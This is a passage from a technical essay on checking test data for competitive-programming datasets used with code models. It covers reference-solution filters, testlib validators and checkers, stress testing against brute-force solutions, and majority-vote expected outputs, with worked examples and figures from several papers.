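### Dropping the problems whose reference solution fails

Dataset builders who combine tests from many sources need a way to find broken ones. A common filter runs each problem's reference solution on the stored tests and drops the problem if the solution fails. A failure means something is wrong, such as an incorrect expected output or a long input that a crawler truncated. The filter takes little effort because nobody has to read the problem.

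However, it also drops valid problems. The reference solution for an interactive problem waits for replies that never come, so it always fails. A slow machine can push a correct solution past a tight time limit. A builder who accepts only Python reference solutions also loses every problem without one. Li, Fu and colleagues found no human solution in Python for 24.7% of the problems in the APPS test set and 26.1% of those in the CodeContests test set. These problems are probably harder than average, since Python is slow and contestants avoid it when time limits are tight.

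Whether the filter keeps a problem with several right answers depends on where the stored answers came from. Suppose a problem asks for an order for ten unrelated tasks, so any order is correct. If the stored order came from the contest's authors and the reference solution is a contestant's program, the two orders will almost certainly differ, and the filter will drop the problem. If the reference solution produced the stored order, it will pass, and the problem will stay in the dataset with a judge that rejects nearly every correct program. When the filter drops problems with several right answers, a model trained on the dataset gets little practice at a common kind of problem.

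The filter cannot detect weak tests, because a correct solution passes whether there are 200 tests, two or none. *Rufus-Air* avoids the last case by first discarding every problem without tests.

Some developers use a strong language model in place of a reference solution. *Rufus-Air* keeps a problem only if at least one program by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, passes its tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* made eight attempts at each problem with DeepSeek-R1 and excluded the problems where all eight failed. This method can't distinguish a broken problem from a hard one. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a problem once in ten attempts on average, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time. Problems with weak tests are also more likely to be kept, because a wrong program may pass them.

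Builders can reduce these losses by deciding openly which problems to exclude. *AceReason-Nemotron* removed interactive and multiple-answer problems by rule before trying DeepSeek-R1 on the rest, and 8,520 problems remained after all filtering. *CodeContests+* lists what it removed from CodeContests, including interactive problems, problems that need images, April Fools' jokes and problems with no correct submission. These removals reduced the dataset from 13,610 problems to 11,690. It kept problems with several right answers and supplied checkers for them. *Seed1.5-Thinking* requires a checker for every problem.

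Another option is to remove individual tests. When DeepMind's researchers cleaned CodeContests, they ran all its Python and C++ submissions on all the tests. They first removed submissions that passed no tests, then tests on which fewer than 10% of the remaining submissions printed anything, and finally submissions that passed fewer than 10% of the remaining tests. The second step could remove a corrupted input while keeping the problem in the dataset, but it would not remove a test with a wrong expected answer, because the programs would still print something.

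## What goes wrong when a test input breaks the problem's own rules?

Wang and colleagues ran validators on CodeContests and found that about a third of its machine-made tests break a rule in the problem statement, although all of them had passed a filter that required 30 programs to agree on the output. An invalid input can make a correct program fail. It can also make a wrong program fail for a reason unrelated to its mistake, which makes the tests look stronger than they are.

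### What a validator checks

Fefer_Ivan says validators should be "absolutely formal", accepting a test if and only if it meets every condition in the statement. Besides ranges and layout, these conditions can cover structure, such as a network being a tree or all points being distinct.

The validator below is for the task-ordering problem with up to 200,000 tasks and 200,000 rules. It uses the testlib functions explained by I_love_Hoang_Yen (2015), in *[testlib] Validators*.

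```
#include "testlib.h"
#include <vector>

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerValidation(argc, argv);
    int n = inf.readInt(1, 200000, "n");
    inf.readSpace();
    int m = inf.readInt(0, 200000, "m");
    inf.readEoln();

    std::vector<std::vector<int>> later(n + 1);
    std::vector<int> waiting(n + 1, 0), order;
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
        int a = inf.readInt(1, n, "a");
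        inf.readSpace();
        int b = inf.readInt(1, n, "b");
        inf.readEoln();
        later[a].push_back(b);
        waiting[b]++;
    }
    inf.readEof();

    for (int t = 1; t <= n; t++)
        if (waiting[t] == 0) order.push_back(t);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < order.size(); i++)
        for (int b : later[order[i]])
            if (--waiting[b] == 0) order.push_back(b);
    ensuref((int)order.size() == n, "The rules contain a cycle");
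}
```

`registerValidation` marks the program as a validator and opens the test file under the name `inf`. The first `readInt` reads the number of tasks and stops with an error if that number is below 1 or above 200,000. The text in quotation marks is only a label that identifies the out-of-range number in the error message.

`readSpace` accepts exactly one space. If there are two, the next `readInt` fails because it reads a space instead of a digit. `readEoln` requires the line to end there and works with both Windows and Linux line endings.

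The loop reads the m rules and stores them. The upper bound for `a` and `b` is n, not 200,000, so if there are only four tasks, a rule can't include task 5. If the file has fewer rules than the first line specifies, `readInt` finds no number and fails. If it has more, `readEof` fails because it requires the file to end after the m-th rule.

The lines so far check each number separately. The remaining lines check the stored rules together for cycles, using the counting method from the first section. If a cycle exists, its tasks never become ready, so `order` ends up shorter than n and `ensuref` stops the validator with the message. This also catches a rule such as "5 before 5".

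Many problems put several cases in one file and limit their total size. The statement might allow 1,000 cases of up to 200,000 tasks each, but at most 200,000 tasks in the whole file. The validator has to keep a running total and check it against this limit. Otherwise, it would accept a file with 200 million tasks, and correct programs would run out of time. The validator in the Codeforces tutorial also calls `setTestCase` at the start of each case so that error messages include the number of the faulty case.

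### A cycle in the input

The small example from the first section has four tasks and the rules 1 before 3, 2 before 3 and 3 before 4. Suppose a random mutation changes one digit, turning "2 before 3" into "4 before 3". The numbers are still in range and the layout is still valid, but tasks 3 and 4 must now each come before the other, so no correct order exists.

The table shows what five programs do with this input. All five are correct on every input the statement allows. Two use depth-first search, which starts at a task, follows the rules to the tasks that must come later, and places each task in front of those already placed.

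| Correct program | Result on the invalid input |
|---|---|
| Counting method, prints what it has | 1 2 |
| Counting method, prints a list of fixed length | 1 2 0 0 |
| Counting method, repeats until it has printed four tasks | never ends |
| Depth-first search, starting from task 1 | 2 1 3 4 |
| Depth-first search, starting from task 4 | 1 2 4 3 |

All five results differ, so a judge that requires an exact match accepts only programs that behave like the reference solution.

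A proper checker is just as unfair to the submissions, but it makes the fault easy to find, because running it on the stored answers will show one of them failing.

The CodeContests filter would probably discard this input, but inputs with milder violations can pass it. Suppose the statement limits n to 100 and a mutated input has n = 130. Most programs handle this, but one that reserved space for exactly 100 numbers may crash.

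Together, such tests can reject many correct programs. If a test rejects 2% of correct programs, there is a 55% chance that 30 correct programs will all pass it. CodeContests has about 100 tests per problem. If a third of them, or 33 tests, each rejected a different random 2% of correct programs, 49% of correct programs would fail at least one. The real loss would be smaller, because a program with too little space would fail many of the 33 tests and a more generous one would fail none.

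### Wrong programs that fail for the wrong reason

In the organisers' table of verdicts, only the fourth test, with shuffled numbers, caught the program that prints 1 to n. Suppose a dataset keeps the first three tests but replaces the fourth with the input that contains a cycle. On that input, the program prints "1 2 3 4" and fails, whether the judge uses a stored answer or a checker.

An evaluation on labelled submissions would count this as a wrong program correctly rejected. But programs without the bug also fail on the cyclic input. Once a validator removes that input, the program that prints 1 to n passes every test. *CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect and found a small one after removing invalid inputs from an existing dataset.

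An invalid input that no program can pass rejects every wrong submission, so it has a perfect true negative rate. Dataset builders who choose tests by how many wrong programs they catch will therefore tend to collect invalid inputs, unless they also check the true positive rate or use a validator.

Invalid tests don't always change the verdicts. After a contest at the University of Waterloo, the organisers withdrew five inputs that broke one problem's specification and retested every submission without them. No verdict changed, because each program that had failed on an invalid input had also failed in the same way on a valid one. But a correct program could have failed only on the invalid inputs and been wrongly rejected, so the organisers could not have known that their results were fair without retesting.

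### Invalid data at the World Finals

Experienced organisers make this mistake too. Wang and colleagues cite the 2007 ICPC World Finals, where Problem J had an incorrect test because of the problem setter's error. According to ICPC's *The 2007 World Champions*, 88 teams, chosen from 6,099, competed in the finals. The Codeforces tutorial uses the same contest to persuade problem setters to write validators. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the tutorial explains what was wrong with the test.

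An earlier, better-documented case is Problem F at the 2000 World Finals, whose test data had a defect that nobody found until after the contest. In *Problem F*, an email to the coaches, contest director Poucher (2000) describes how it got through. Two judges had solved the problem in three languages, and their programs had run correctly on the contest machines two days before the contest. A third judge looked through the data during the contest and missed the defect. ICPC counts six judges' solutions and several reviews of the problem in total.

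Poucher doesn't name the defect, but he remarks that solving the problem in general took only a minute longer than solving it for "strongly connected" data, meaning networks of one-way links in which every point can be reached from every other. The remark suggests that the problem statement guaranteed a strongly connected network, but the data included one that wasn't. In that case, only programs that relied on the guarantee would have failed. This would also explain why six solutions agreed, if the judges had all written the general version.

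The organisers rebuilt the contest machines, repaired the data and judged Problem F again. They merged the old and new rankings, generally giving each team the better of its two places, and sent out new certificates. If the defect was a broken promise of this kind, a validator would have found it easily by searching from any one point twice, once along the links and once against them, and checking that both searches reached every point.

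### How many tests are valid

Wang and colleagues used validators written by a language model to check all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests. About 0.79 million, or 67.1%, passed.

The *CodeHacker* experiments used 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, half of which needed a special judge, and compared the tests that different datasets provide for them. A language model tested each problem's validator with invalid inputs that the validator should reject and unusual but valid ones, such as inputs of the smallest allowed size, that it should accept. The researchers repaired any validator that failed, and people reviewed every changed validator.

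| Dataset | How it got its inputs | Valid, by Wang and colleagues | Valid, by *CodeHacker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Random mutation | 67.1% | 71.41% |
| TACO | Partly written directly by GPT-4 | not measured | 81.84% |
| HardTests (from *HARDTESTGEN*) | Written or generated with a language model | not measured | 97.32% |
| CodeContests+ | Generators, with validators | 100% | 99.66% |

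The order is expected, given how each dataset got its inputs. For CodeContests+, the system also sent each rejected input back to the model with the reason, so that the model could correct the generator.

The 100% in the third column is guaranteed because Wang and colleagues kept only the tests that their own validators accepted, so the fourth column is the better measure. It suggests that the original validators let through about one invalid test in 300.

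These percentages probably overstate the share of tests that could change a verdict, because a validator rejects an input for a harmless stray space just as it does for a cycle in a graph that should have none.

### Why two validators disagree

The two results for CodeContests differ by 4.3 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every problem's tests were either all valid or all invalid, choosing 2,000 problems at random would typically shift the result by only about one point. But the 2,000 problems were not a plain random sample, since half of them needed a special judge, and this may explain some of the gap. The validators would have to account for the rest.

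A validator can be too strict. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes understood a constraint but coded it incorrectly, so the validator crashed or rejected valid inputs. They caught most of these errors by running each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which should pass.

A validator can also be too loose because the model overlooked a constraint. The sample inputs can't reveal this error, since even a validator that accepted everything would accept them. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to find such errors. The *CodeHacker* attacks with invalid inputs were meant to provide one, and Polygon's "invalid" tests have the same purpose.

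Wang and colleagues' example validator is more than 200 lines long but still too loose. The problem, *Color the Map Extreme*, gives the borders of several countries as polygons and asks for the fewest colours needed so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The validator checks the coordinates, the direction in which the corners are listed and whether a border crosses itself. But it doesn't check the statement's limit of 35 maps per file, so a file with hundreds of difficult maps would pass, and a correct program could exceed the time limit.

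The validator also doesn't fully enforce the rule that countries may not share any area. It checks only whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another or whether two borders cross. If the same square appears twice, every corner lies on the other square's border and no borders cross, so the validator accepts both.

### Promises that are hard to check

Some problem statements include guarantees about the input that are hard to check. Fefer_Ivan gives the example of a guarantee that a solution exists, and warns that it makes a validator much more complicated. In the task-ordering problem, the validator had to solve the whole problem to check the guarantee that the rules contain no cycle.

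That was possible because the problem is easy. *CodeHacker* mentions the promise that a network contains a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once. There is no known way to quickly decide whether any given large network has one.

A generator can guarantee the promised route through all the points without having to search for one. It puts the points in a random order, links each to the next, and then adds other links to hide the route. The validator receives only the finished file, which doesn't mark the route. If the problem asks contestants to print the route, the checker can confirm that one exists by testing the reference solution's output. Otherwise the generator would have to save the route in a separate file for another program to check. Mutated inputs and inputs that contestants submit as hacks don't come with such a file.

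In *CodeHacker*, experts wrote or corrected the validator or checker by hand when the model couldn't, which happened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. Experts later inspected 600 of the generated inputs and found them all valid, so probably less than about 0.5% of the generated inputs are invalid.

### Rules that the statement leaves out

Sometimes the statement doesn't make clear whether an input is valid. The task-ordering statement, for example, leaves out whether the same rule may appear twice. One natural program keeps the tasks that must follow each task in a set, which ignores repeats, but adds one to the later task's counter for every rule it reads. If "1 before 3" appears twice, the counter for task 3 goes up by two and comes down by one, so the program never prints task 3. The program is correct only if repeats are forbidden.

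Repeated pairs are also common because the generator from the first section draws pairs of tasks at random. With 200,000 tasks and 200,000 rules, the expected number of repeated pairs is about one, and about 63% of such inputs contain at least one. A validator that forbids repeats would reject most of the large random tests, while one that allows them would accept all of these tests. Neither validator contradicts the problem statement.

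Contest organisers can settle such a question by changing the statement. People who copy the problem later have to guess or leave the problem out. Wang and colleagues removed problems with unclear requirements or no limits on data size.

Archived copies of a problem can also preserve mistakes in its statement. The Internet Problem Solving Contest (IPSC) organisers say that the statement of Problem H from 2007 described the input format incorrectly. They corrected the version on their website, but the downloadable archives still contain the error. A validator written from the archived statement might reject the official tests, even though the tests were correct.

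## How does comparison with a slow, simple program expose errors?

If a reference solution has a bug, some of the stored outputs are wrong, and the judge will reject correct programs. A validator can't catch this because the inputs are valid. Programmers look for such bugs by stress testing, which means running the program and a brute-force solution on many small inputs until their outputs differ. Contestants use the same method, and USACO Guide's *Basic Debugging*, a tutorial for students preparing for the USA Computing Olympiad, suggests it to anyone whose program gets the verdict "wrong answer".

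### The loop

1. Generate a small input from a seed and run the validator on it.
2. Run the candidate program and the brute-force solution on the input.
3. Let the checker compare the two outputs.
4. If they agree, move to the next seed and start again.
5. If they disagree, stop, and shrink the input for as long as the disagreement remains.

One example is a problem that gives some coin values and an amount, and asks for the fewest coins that add up to exactly that amount. Each value may be used any number of times. A greedy program always takes the largest coin that still fits. This works for euro coins, so a contestant might believe that it always works. The brute-force solution tries every coin as the first one, solves the remaining amount in the same way and keeps the result with the fewest coins.

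```
import random

def greedy(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for c in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        count += amount // c
        amount %= c
    return count

def brute(coins, amount):
    if amount == 0:
        return 0
    return 1 + min(brute(coins, amount - c) for c in coins if c <= amount)

for seed in range(1, 3001):
    random.seed(seed)
    coins = [1] + random.sample(range(2, 10), 2)
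    amount = random.randint(1, 15)
    if greedy(coins, amount) != brute(coins, amount):
        print("disagreement:", seed, coins, amount)
        break
```

Each seed gives a coin of value 1, two other coins with values between 2 and 9, and an amount up to 15. The script needs no separate validator because these inputs are valid by construction. It can compare the two outputs directly, without a checker, because only one number is correct. If the problem also asked which coins to use, a checker would have to verify that the candidate's coins add up to the amount and that their number matches the brute-force result. *Stress Testing*, a tutorial by a competitive programmer, adds a checker to the loop for such problems.

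Suppose the script stops at coins 1, 3 and 4 and amount 14. The greedy program pays 4+4+4+1+1, which is five coins, and the best answer is 4+4+3+3, which is four. To shrink the input, the programmer could lower the amount by one, but the two programs agree on 13, so that leads nowhere. Trying every amount from 1 upwards works better:

| Amount | Greedy program | Brute-force solution |
|---|---|---|
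| 1 | 1 coin (1) | 1 coin |
| 2 | 2 coins (1+1) | 2 coins |
| 3 | 1 coin (3) | 1 coin |
| 4 | 1 coin (4) | 1 coin |
| 5 | 2 coins (4+1) | 2 coins |
| 6 | **3 coins (4+1+1)** | **2 coins (3+3)** |

The two programs agree if either the 3 or the 4 is removed, so the example of amount 6 with all three coins cannot be made smaller. It also shows why the greedy method fails, which would be hard to see with an amount of 100,000.

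A disagreement doesn't prove that the candidate is wrong. The brute-force solution might have a typo, the input might be invalid or the checker might have a bug. If the input is small, the programmer can usually work out the right answer by hand.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a bug appears on a fraction $q$ of the inputs that the generator can produce. One random test misses it with probability $1 - q$, so the chance that at least one of $N$ independent tests catches it is

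$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

With coins 1, 3 and 4, the greedy program fails on 3 of the 15 amounts, so ten random amounts catch it 89% of the time. Running 3,000 random tests gives a 95% chance of catching a bug that appears on one input in 1,000, but only a 0.3% chance of catching one that appears on one input in a million.

The formula assumes that the tests differ in ways that matter. In a discussion on PR_0202's Codeforces blog, one programmer estimates that 75% of the tests from their library look alike in some way and expects plain random numbers to do much worse.

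The choice of inputs often matters more than their number, because it changes $q$. Suppose a program fails whenever two of its five input numbers are equal. If the generator draws the numbers from 1 to 5, 96% of the inputs contain an equal pair. If it draws them from 1 to a billion, about one input in 100 million does, and 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss the bug.

Large inputs can also hide a mistake. If the task-ordering problem asked for the length of the longest chain of rules, a program that miscounted a few short chains would still print the right answer on most large random inputs. On an input with three rules, the miscounted chain is more likely to be the longest.

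For very small sizes, a programmer can test every input instead of drawing random ones. There are 543 ways to choose rules for four tasks without creating a cycle, and 29,281 for five tasks, ignoring repeated rules and the order in which the file lists them. A computer can test all of these quickly, and any bug that one of them triggers is certain to show up. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, since seven tasks already allow more than a billion sets of rules.

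Zhou and colleagues measured how much exhaustive small inputs improve a test suite that also has large random inputs and inputs meant to slow programs down. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, leaving out the exhaustive inputs raised the share of wrong programs accepted from 1.3% to 1.7%, and leaving out the random and extreme inputs raised it to 1.6%. Each figure has a margin of about 0.2 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that exhaustive inputs help and doesn't establish which kind helps more.

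### What small inputs miss

Stress testing reveals almost nothing about speed, because slow programs can pass when all the inputs are small. The brute-force function above finishes almost instantly for amounts up to 15, but with coins 1, 3 and 4 it calls itself more than 2.5 million times for an amount of 30 and nearly 5 trillion times for an amount of 60.

Small inputs also rarely cause overflow. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. Five numbers up to 10 add up to at most 50, but 200,000 numbers up to a billion can add up to 200 trillion. A short input can still test for overflow if its values are large and the brute-force solution's running time doesn't depend on them. For example, five numbers near a billion add up to more than the limit, and trying every subset of them takes about as long as it would for small numbers. This doesn't work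 for the coin problem, because its brute-force solution slows down as the amount grows.

Some bugs appear only when a full-size input has a particular structure. A depth-first search that calls itself once for each task in a chain may work for 1,000 tasks but crash on 200,000 because it runs out of memory for nested calls. Random large inputs seldom contain such a long chain, so someone has to write that test deliberately.

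The hardest errors to find are misreadings of the problem statement, because the same person often writes both programs. Suppose the coin problem allows each coin to be used only once, and the author overlooks this. Both programs would then report two coins (3+3) for amount 6, which is impossible to pay with one coin of each value. Random tests would not expose the mistake, because both programs make it. The sample tests might reveal it if one of them depends on the rule. Otherwise, only a tester who reads the statement afresh is likely to notice it.

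### Brute-force solutions written by language models

Most problems in a training dataset come without a brute-force solution. In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write one for each problem, reasoning that a slow solution is much easier to write than a fast one. They asked ChatGPT for both kinds of solution and judged them without time limits, so a slow program could count as correct even when they had asked for a fast one.

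| Problems | Correct when asked for a brute-force solution | Correct when asked for an efficient one |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval (short functions that need no special algorithm) | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The difference on CodeContests is large because most of the difficulty in a contest problem is finding a fast method. The model's attempts at the efficient version failed because they gave wrong answers, even with unlimited time.

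ALGO works much like the script above. The model writes a brute-force solution, retrying until it passes the examples in the problem statement. It also writes a generator and a validator. The experimenters limit each input variable to a length of 10 and skip any input on which the brute-force solution takes too long.

One example problem is to find how quickly a group of mechanics can repair some cars, where a mechanic of rank r takes r·n² minutes to repair n cars. With ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 and ten cars, the brute-force solution tries all 286 ways to divide the work. The fastest takes 16 minutes. A greedy program written by the model gave a different answer and failed, while a correct program based on binary search passed.

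Better tests helped the system choose which program to submit. ChatGPT wrote 20 programs for each CodeContests problem. Choosing one at random solved 4.4% of the problems, choosing with tests that ChatGPT wrote directly solved 6.8%, and choosing with ALGO's tests solved 12.0%. In a similar experiment with programs by Codex, an older model, going beyond 30 tests per problem added very little. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quality of the brute-force solutions and the small inputs caused this limit.

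Their verdicts also agreed with the official judge 94.78% of the time on CodeContests, compared with 57.39% for the examples in the statements alone. The first figure looks surprisingly high, since 28% of the brute-force solutions were wrong. This is probably because most of the programs being tested were wrong too, and a faulty brute-force solution still rejects most wrong programs. If only 4.4% of the programs were correct, as with ChatGPT's, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the official one 95.6% of the time. On 35 recent LeetCode problems, agreement rose only from 68.57% to 74.29%, a difference of two problems.

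### Checking new problems

Zhou and colleagues use the same comparison to create new problems. Their system, AutoCode, starts from an existing Codeforces problem and has a language model add, remove or change some conditions. The model also writes an efficient reference solution and a brute-force solution for the new version. AutoCode runs both on a large set of tests that includes all small cases, and keeps the problem only if the checker finds their outputs consistent on every test. The brute-force solution may time out on large tests without causing a rejection, and the expected outputs for those tests then depend on the reference solution alone.

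This filter removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. If both percentages describe the same batch, then out of 100 new problems, 86 had a correct reference solution before filtering, as did about 69 of the 73 that passed. The filter would then have removed about 10 of the 14 problems with wrong reference solutions and about 17 of the 86 with correct ones.

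The 17 losses could come from, for example, a bug in the brute-force solution or the checker, or a statement that allows two readings. They do little harm when a model can easily write more problems. The 4 wrong reference solutions that remain matter more. Some may fail only on large inputs, and some may rest on the same misreading as the brute-force solution, since the same model wrote both.

In *Solvita*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat brute force as one of several types of reference solution. Their system tries to learn which type works best for each kind of problem, and uses a new type if too few of its generated tests pass an independent check.

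### Agreement without a trusted program

Brute-force solutions can't supply expected outputs for large inputs. *rStar-Coder* (2025), a training dataset, instead uses the most common output among fast programs. A language model wrote 1.57 million new problems for it, based on 37,754 existing ones, and none of the new problems had a reference solution.

For each new problem, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote 16 programs, and the researchers ran them all on at least 50 inputs, ranging from tiny ones to 100,000 elements. If enough programs printed the same outputs on the whole set, the researchers accepted those outputs and programs. They required 60% agreement, or 10 of the 16 programs. For new versions of Codeforces problems rated above 1600, which are harder, they required only 40%, or 7 programs. About 380,000 problems, or 24%, passed.

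CodeContests used a similar rule, but its 30 programs were human solutions that a contest judge had already accepted. In rStar-Coder, agreement is the only evidence that any of the programs is right. The argument for trusting agreement is that correct programs all print the same outputs, while wrong ones usually fail in different ways.

The researchers tested this on 3,150 inputs for 64 existing problems that had reference solutions. Programs written by QwQ-32B voted on each output, and the vote matched the reference solution 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right.

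The 96.8% is a share of outputs, not problems. The roughly 100 wrong outputs could all come from two of the 64 problems or, if scattered at random, affect about 80% of them. The difference matters little in rStar-Coder, which trains models to imitate the accepted programs, but it would matter to someone who used the tests for an all-or-nothing reward. Accuracy may also be lower on the new problems, because the 64 came from existing collections that QwQ-32B may have partly seen in training, and the new problems may be less clear than ones written by experts.

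The vote fails when many programs make the same mistake. Suppose each program for the coin problem has a 70% chance of being greedy. Then there is an 82% chance that at least 10 of the 16 are greedy. In that case, if the tests include amount 6, the stored answer will be three coins. Stronger inputs don't help, because all the greedy programs fail in the same way.

Lowering the threshold to 40% makes this worse. If each program has a 50% chance of making the same mistake and the remaining outputs all differ, the mistake gets at least 10 votes 23% of the time but at least 7 votes 77% of the time. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) tested 64 programs for each APPS test problem and also found that agreement is reliable when the programs are highly consistent. The lower threshold keeps more hard problems in rStar-Coder, but their outputs are the most likely to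 be wrong.

Other projects report similar accuracy. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on machine-written contest problems and also uses voting, reports an error rate of 5.27% per test. It rewards models for the share of tests they pass, so a single wrong output does less harm, but it lists errors shared by many programs as a remaining limitation. *UniCode* (2025), a benchmark of machine-written problems, tried its test pipeline, which is based on stress testing, on an existing set of problems and found that 94.5% of the tests were correct.

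Brute-force solutions may help catch mistakes that several fast programs share, because a program that tries every possibility doesn't rely on the same faulty shortcut. In *No Stress No Gain*, Singh, Bhowmick and colleagues had o1-mini and o3-mini write several brute-force solutions for each problem and used them to filter the fast programs. They report that this worked better than majority voting on 307 USACO problems. The best result was 246 problems solved.

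*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), by contrast, uses no expected outputs. The model writes inputs for each problem, and the reward depends only on how its own programs behave on them. If most of the programs share a mistake, there is no independent answer to reveal it.

### Models that stress-test their own programs

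*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model often writes brute-force solutions to check its own work. The paper compares o3 with o1-ioi, an earlier system that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

Engineers designed the checking procedure for o1-ioi. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and generators for 256 random inputs, and the system grouped programs that printed the same outputs on all 256. It then used the groups, the public tests and a learned score to choose up to 50 programs to submit. This earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random.

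OpenAI did not give o3 such a procedure. According to the report, o3's checking against brute force emerged during reinforcement learning. The report includes one example, a test that o3 wrote for a string problem. The test fixes the random seed, generates strings of the letters a and b with lengths from 1 to 4, and compares the fast program's answers with the brute-force program's. It stops at the first mismatch and prints the input and both answers.

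The test draws only 10 random combinations of a string and the problem's second parameter, m. There are 98 such combinations for strings of up to four letters, so o3 could have tested all of them with almost no extra computation. If a bug appeared on a tenth of them, ten random draws would catch it about 65% of the time.

Under the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64 points on the 2024 olympiad problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI concludes that techniques such as brute-force checking more than made up for dropping the hand-designed procedure. But the gain from brute-force checking alone is unknown, because o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI doesn't report how often o3 wrote such checks or how it would have scored without them.

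## How can a judge accept any one of many right answers?

Comparing a submission's output with one stored answer is fair only if every correct program prints the same text, so it doesn't work for the task-ordering problem. Decimal answers cause a milder form of this difficulty, since two correct programs may round one third differently and print 0.333333 and 0.33333334. Some problem statements also accept any letter case. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reprints a Codeforces problem whose answer is YES or NO, and the statement also allows "yes" and "Yes".

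A looser comparison is enough to handle differences in rounding and letter case, and the same one works for thousands of problems. If a problem has several correct answers, someone usually has to write a checker for that particular problem.

### Ready-made checkers

Judging platforms supply the common comparisons, so most authors never write a checker. Yandex Contest's *Checkers*, a help page from a Russian judging platform, lists more than 30. These are some of them:

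| Name | What it compares | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| cmp_bytes | Two files, byte by byte | Drawings made of characters, where spaces matter |
| wcmp | Two sequences of tokens | Lists of words or numbers |
| cmp_huge_int | Two whole numbers of any size | Exact counts with hundreds of digits |
| cmp_yesno | Two YES or NO answers | Yes-or-no questions |
| rncmp6 | Two decimal numbers that may differ by 0.000001 | Lengths, averages, probabilities |
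| ok | Nothing, it accepts every output | Problems where an interactor has already given the verdict |

Decimal numbers need the most care. Mirzayanov, in *testlib.h*, uses two conditions and accepts a number that meets either of them. For a positive expected answer $e$, a printed result $r$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they are

$$|r - e| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad e(1-\varepsilon) \le r \le e(1+\varepsilon)$$

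The left condition limits the absolute error and matters for answers close to zero. The right one limits the relative error and matters for large answers. Near a trillion, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so with an absolute tolerance of 0.000001 alone, an answer would have to match the judge's exactly.

A checker that allows relative error is wrong for exact counts. If the answer is 1,000,000,000 and the tolerance is 0.000001, the checker accepts anything within 1,000 of the answer, so an author who needs an exact count should choose a whole-number checker.

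DeepMind's judging code for CodeContests compares outputs by the same rule for every problem. It ignores letter case and differences in spacing, and treats two decimal numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001. When the researchers examined accepted programs by hand, they found no wrong program that had passed because of this rule. But the rule has no relative tolerance, so it could reject a correct program whose answers are very large decimal numbers.

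### Building the task-ordering checker

Zlobober (2015), in *[testlib] Checkers*, describes the usual convention. The judge runs the checker on three files containing the test input, the contestant's output and the answer from the jury, the people who set the problem. In the testlib checker below, these are `inf`, `ouf` and `ans`.

```
#include "testlib.h"
#include <utility>
#include <vector>

int n, m;
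std::vector<std::pair<int, int>> rules;

void checkOrder(InStream& stream) {
    std::vector<int> place(n + 1, 0);
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        int t = stream.readInt(1, n, "task");
        if (place[t] != 0)
            stream.quitf(_wa, "task %d appears twice", t);
        place[t] = i;
    }
    for (auto& r : rules)
        if (place[r.first] > place[r.second])
            stream.quitf(_wa, "task %d must come before task %d",
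                         r.first, r.second);
}

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerTestlibCmd(argc, argv);
    n = inf.readInt();
    m = inf.readInt();
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
        int a = inf.readInt();
        int b = inf.readInt();
        rules.push_back({a, b});
    }
    checkOrder(ans);
    checkOrder(ouf);
    quitf(_ok, "%d tasks in a valid order", n);
}
```

The main function reads the number of tasks and the rules. It doesn't check the input's format or bounds because the validator has already done so.

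`checkOrder` then reads n numbers and checks that each is between 1 and n and that none repeats, which guarantees that every task appears exactly once. The repetition test is easy to forget. Without it, in the small example with the rules 1 before 3, 2 before 3 and 3 before 4, the checker would accept "2 2 3 4". Task 1 is missing from that output, so its position stays at 0 and the checker treats it as coming before every other task.

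While reading the order, the function records each task's position in `place`, so it can test a rule by comparing two stored positions. Searching the whole order for each rule could take tens of billions of steps with 200,000 tasks and 200,000 rules, which would make the checker too slow.

Testlib checks for leftover text itself, so the code contains no test for it. Before accepting an output, the library looks for anything other than white space after the part the checker has read. If it finds something, it rejects the submission with the message "Extra information in the output file".

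For the small example, the checker gives these results:

| Contestant's output | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 1 3 4 | Accepted |
| 1 3 2 4 | Wrong answer, task 2 must come before task 3 |
| 2 2 3 4 | Wrong answer, task 2 appears twice |
| 1 2 3 5 | Wrong answer, 5 is outside the range 1 to 4 |
| 1 2 3 | Wrong format, the output ends too early |
| 1 2 3 4 2 1 3 4 | Wrong format, extra text after the order |

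`main` calls `checkOrder` on the jury's answer as well as the contestant's. If the contestant's order breaks a rule, the verdict is "wrong answer". If the jury's order breaks one, testlib changes the verdict to "fail", which means the organisers must investigate. An input with a cycle would therefore produce a "fail" on the first submission. Other libraries make the same distinction. CPLib's *User Guide*, for example, calls the second result "Internal Error".

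Running a checker on every test takes time, which adds up when a training run judges thousands of programs. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for running and judging programs during training, saves time by first comparing the output with the stored answer and starting the checker only if the two differ. This is safe as long as the stored answer is right. If it is wrong, the system accepts every program that repeats the mistake, without running the checker that could have caught it.

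### Problems that ask for the best answer

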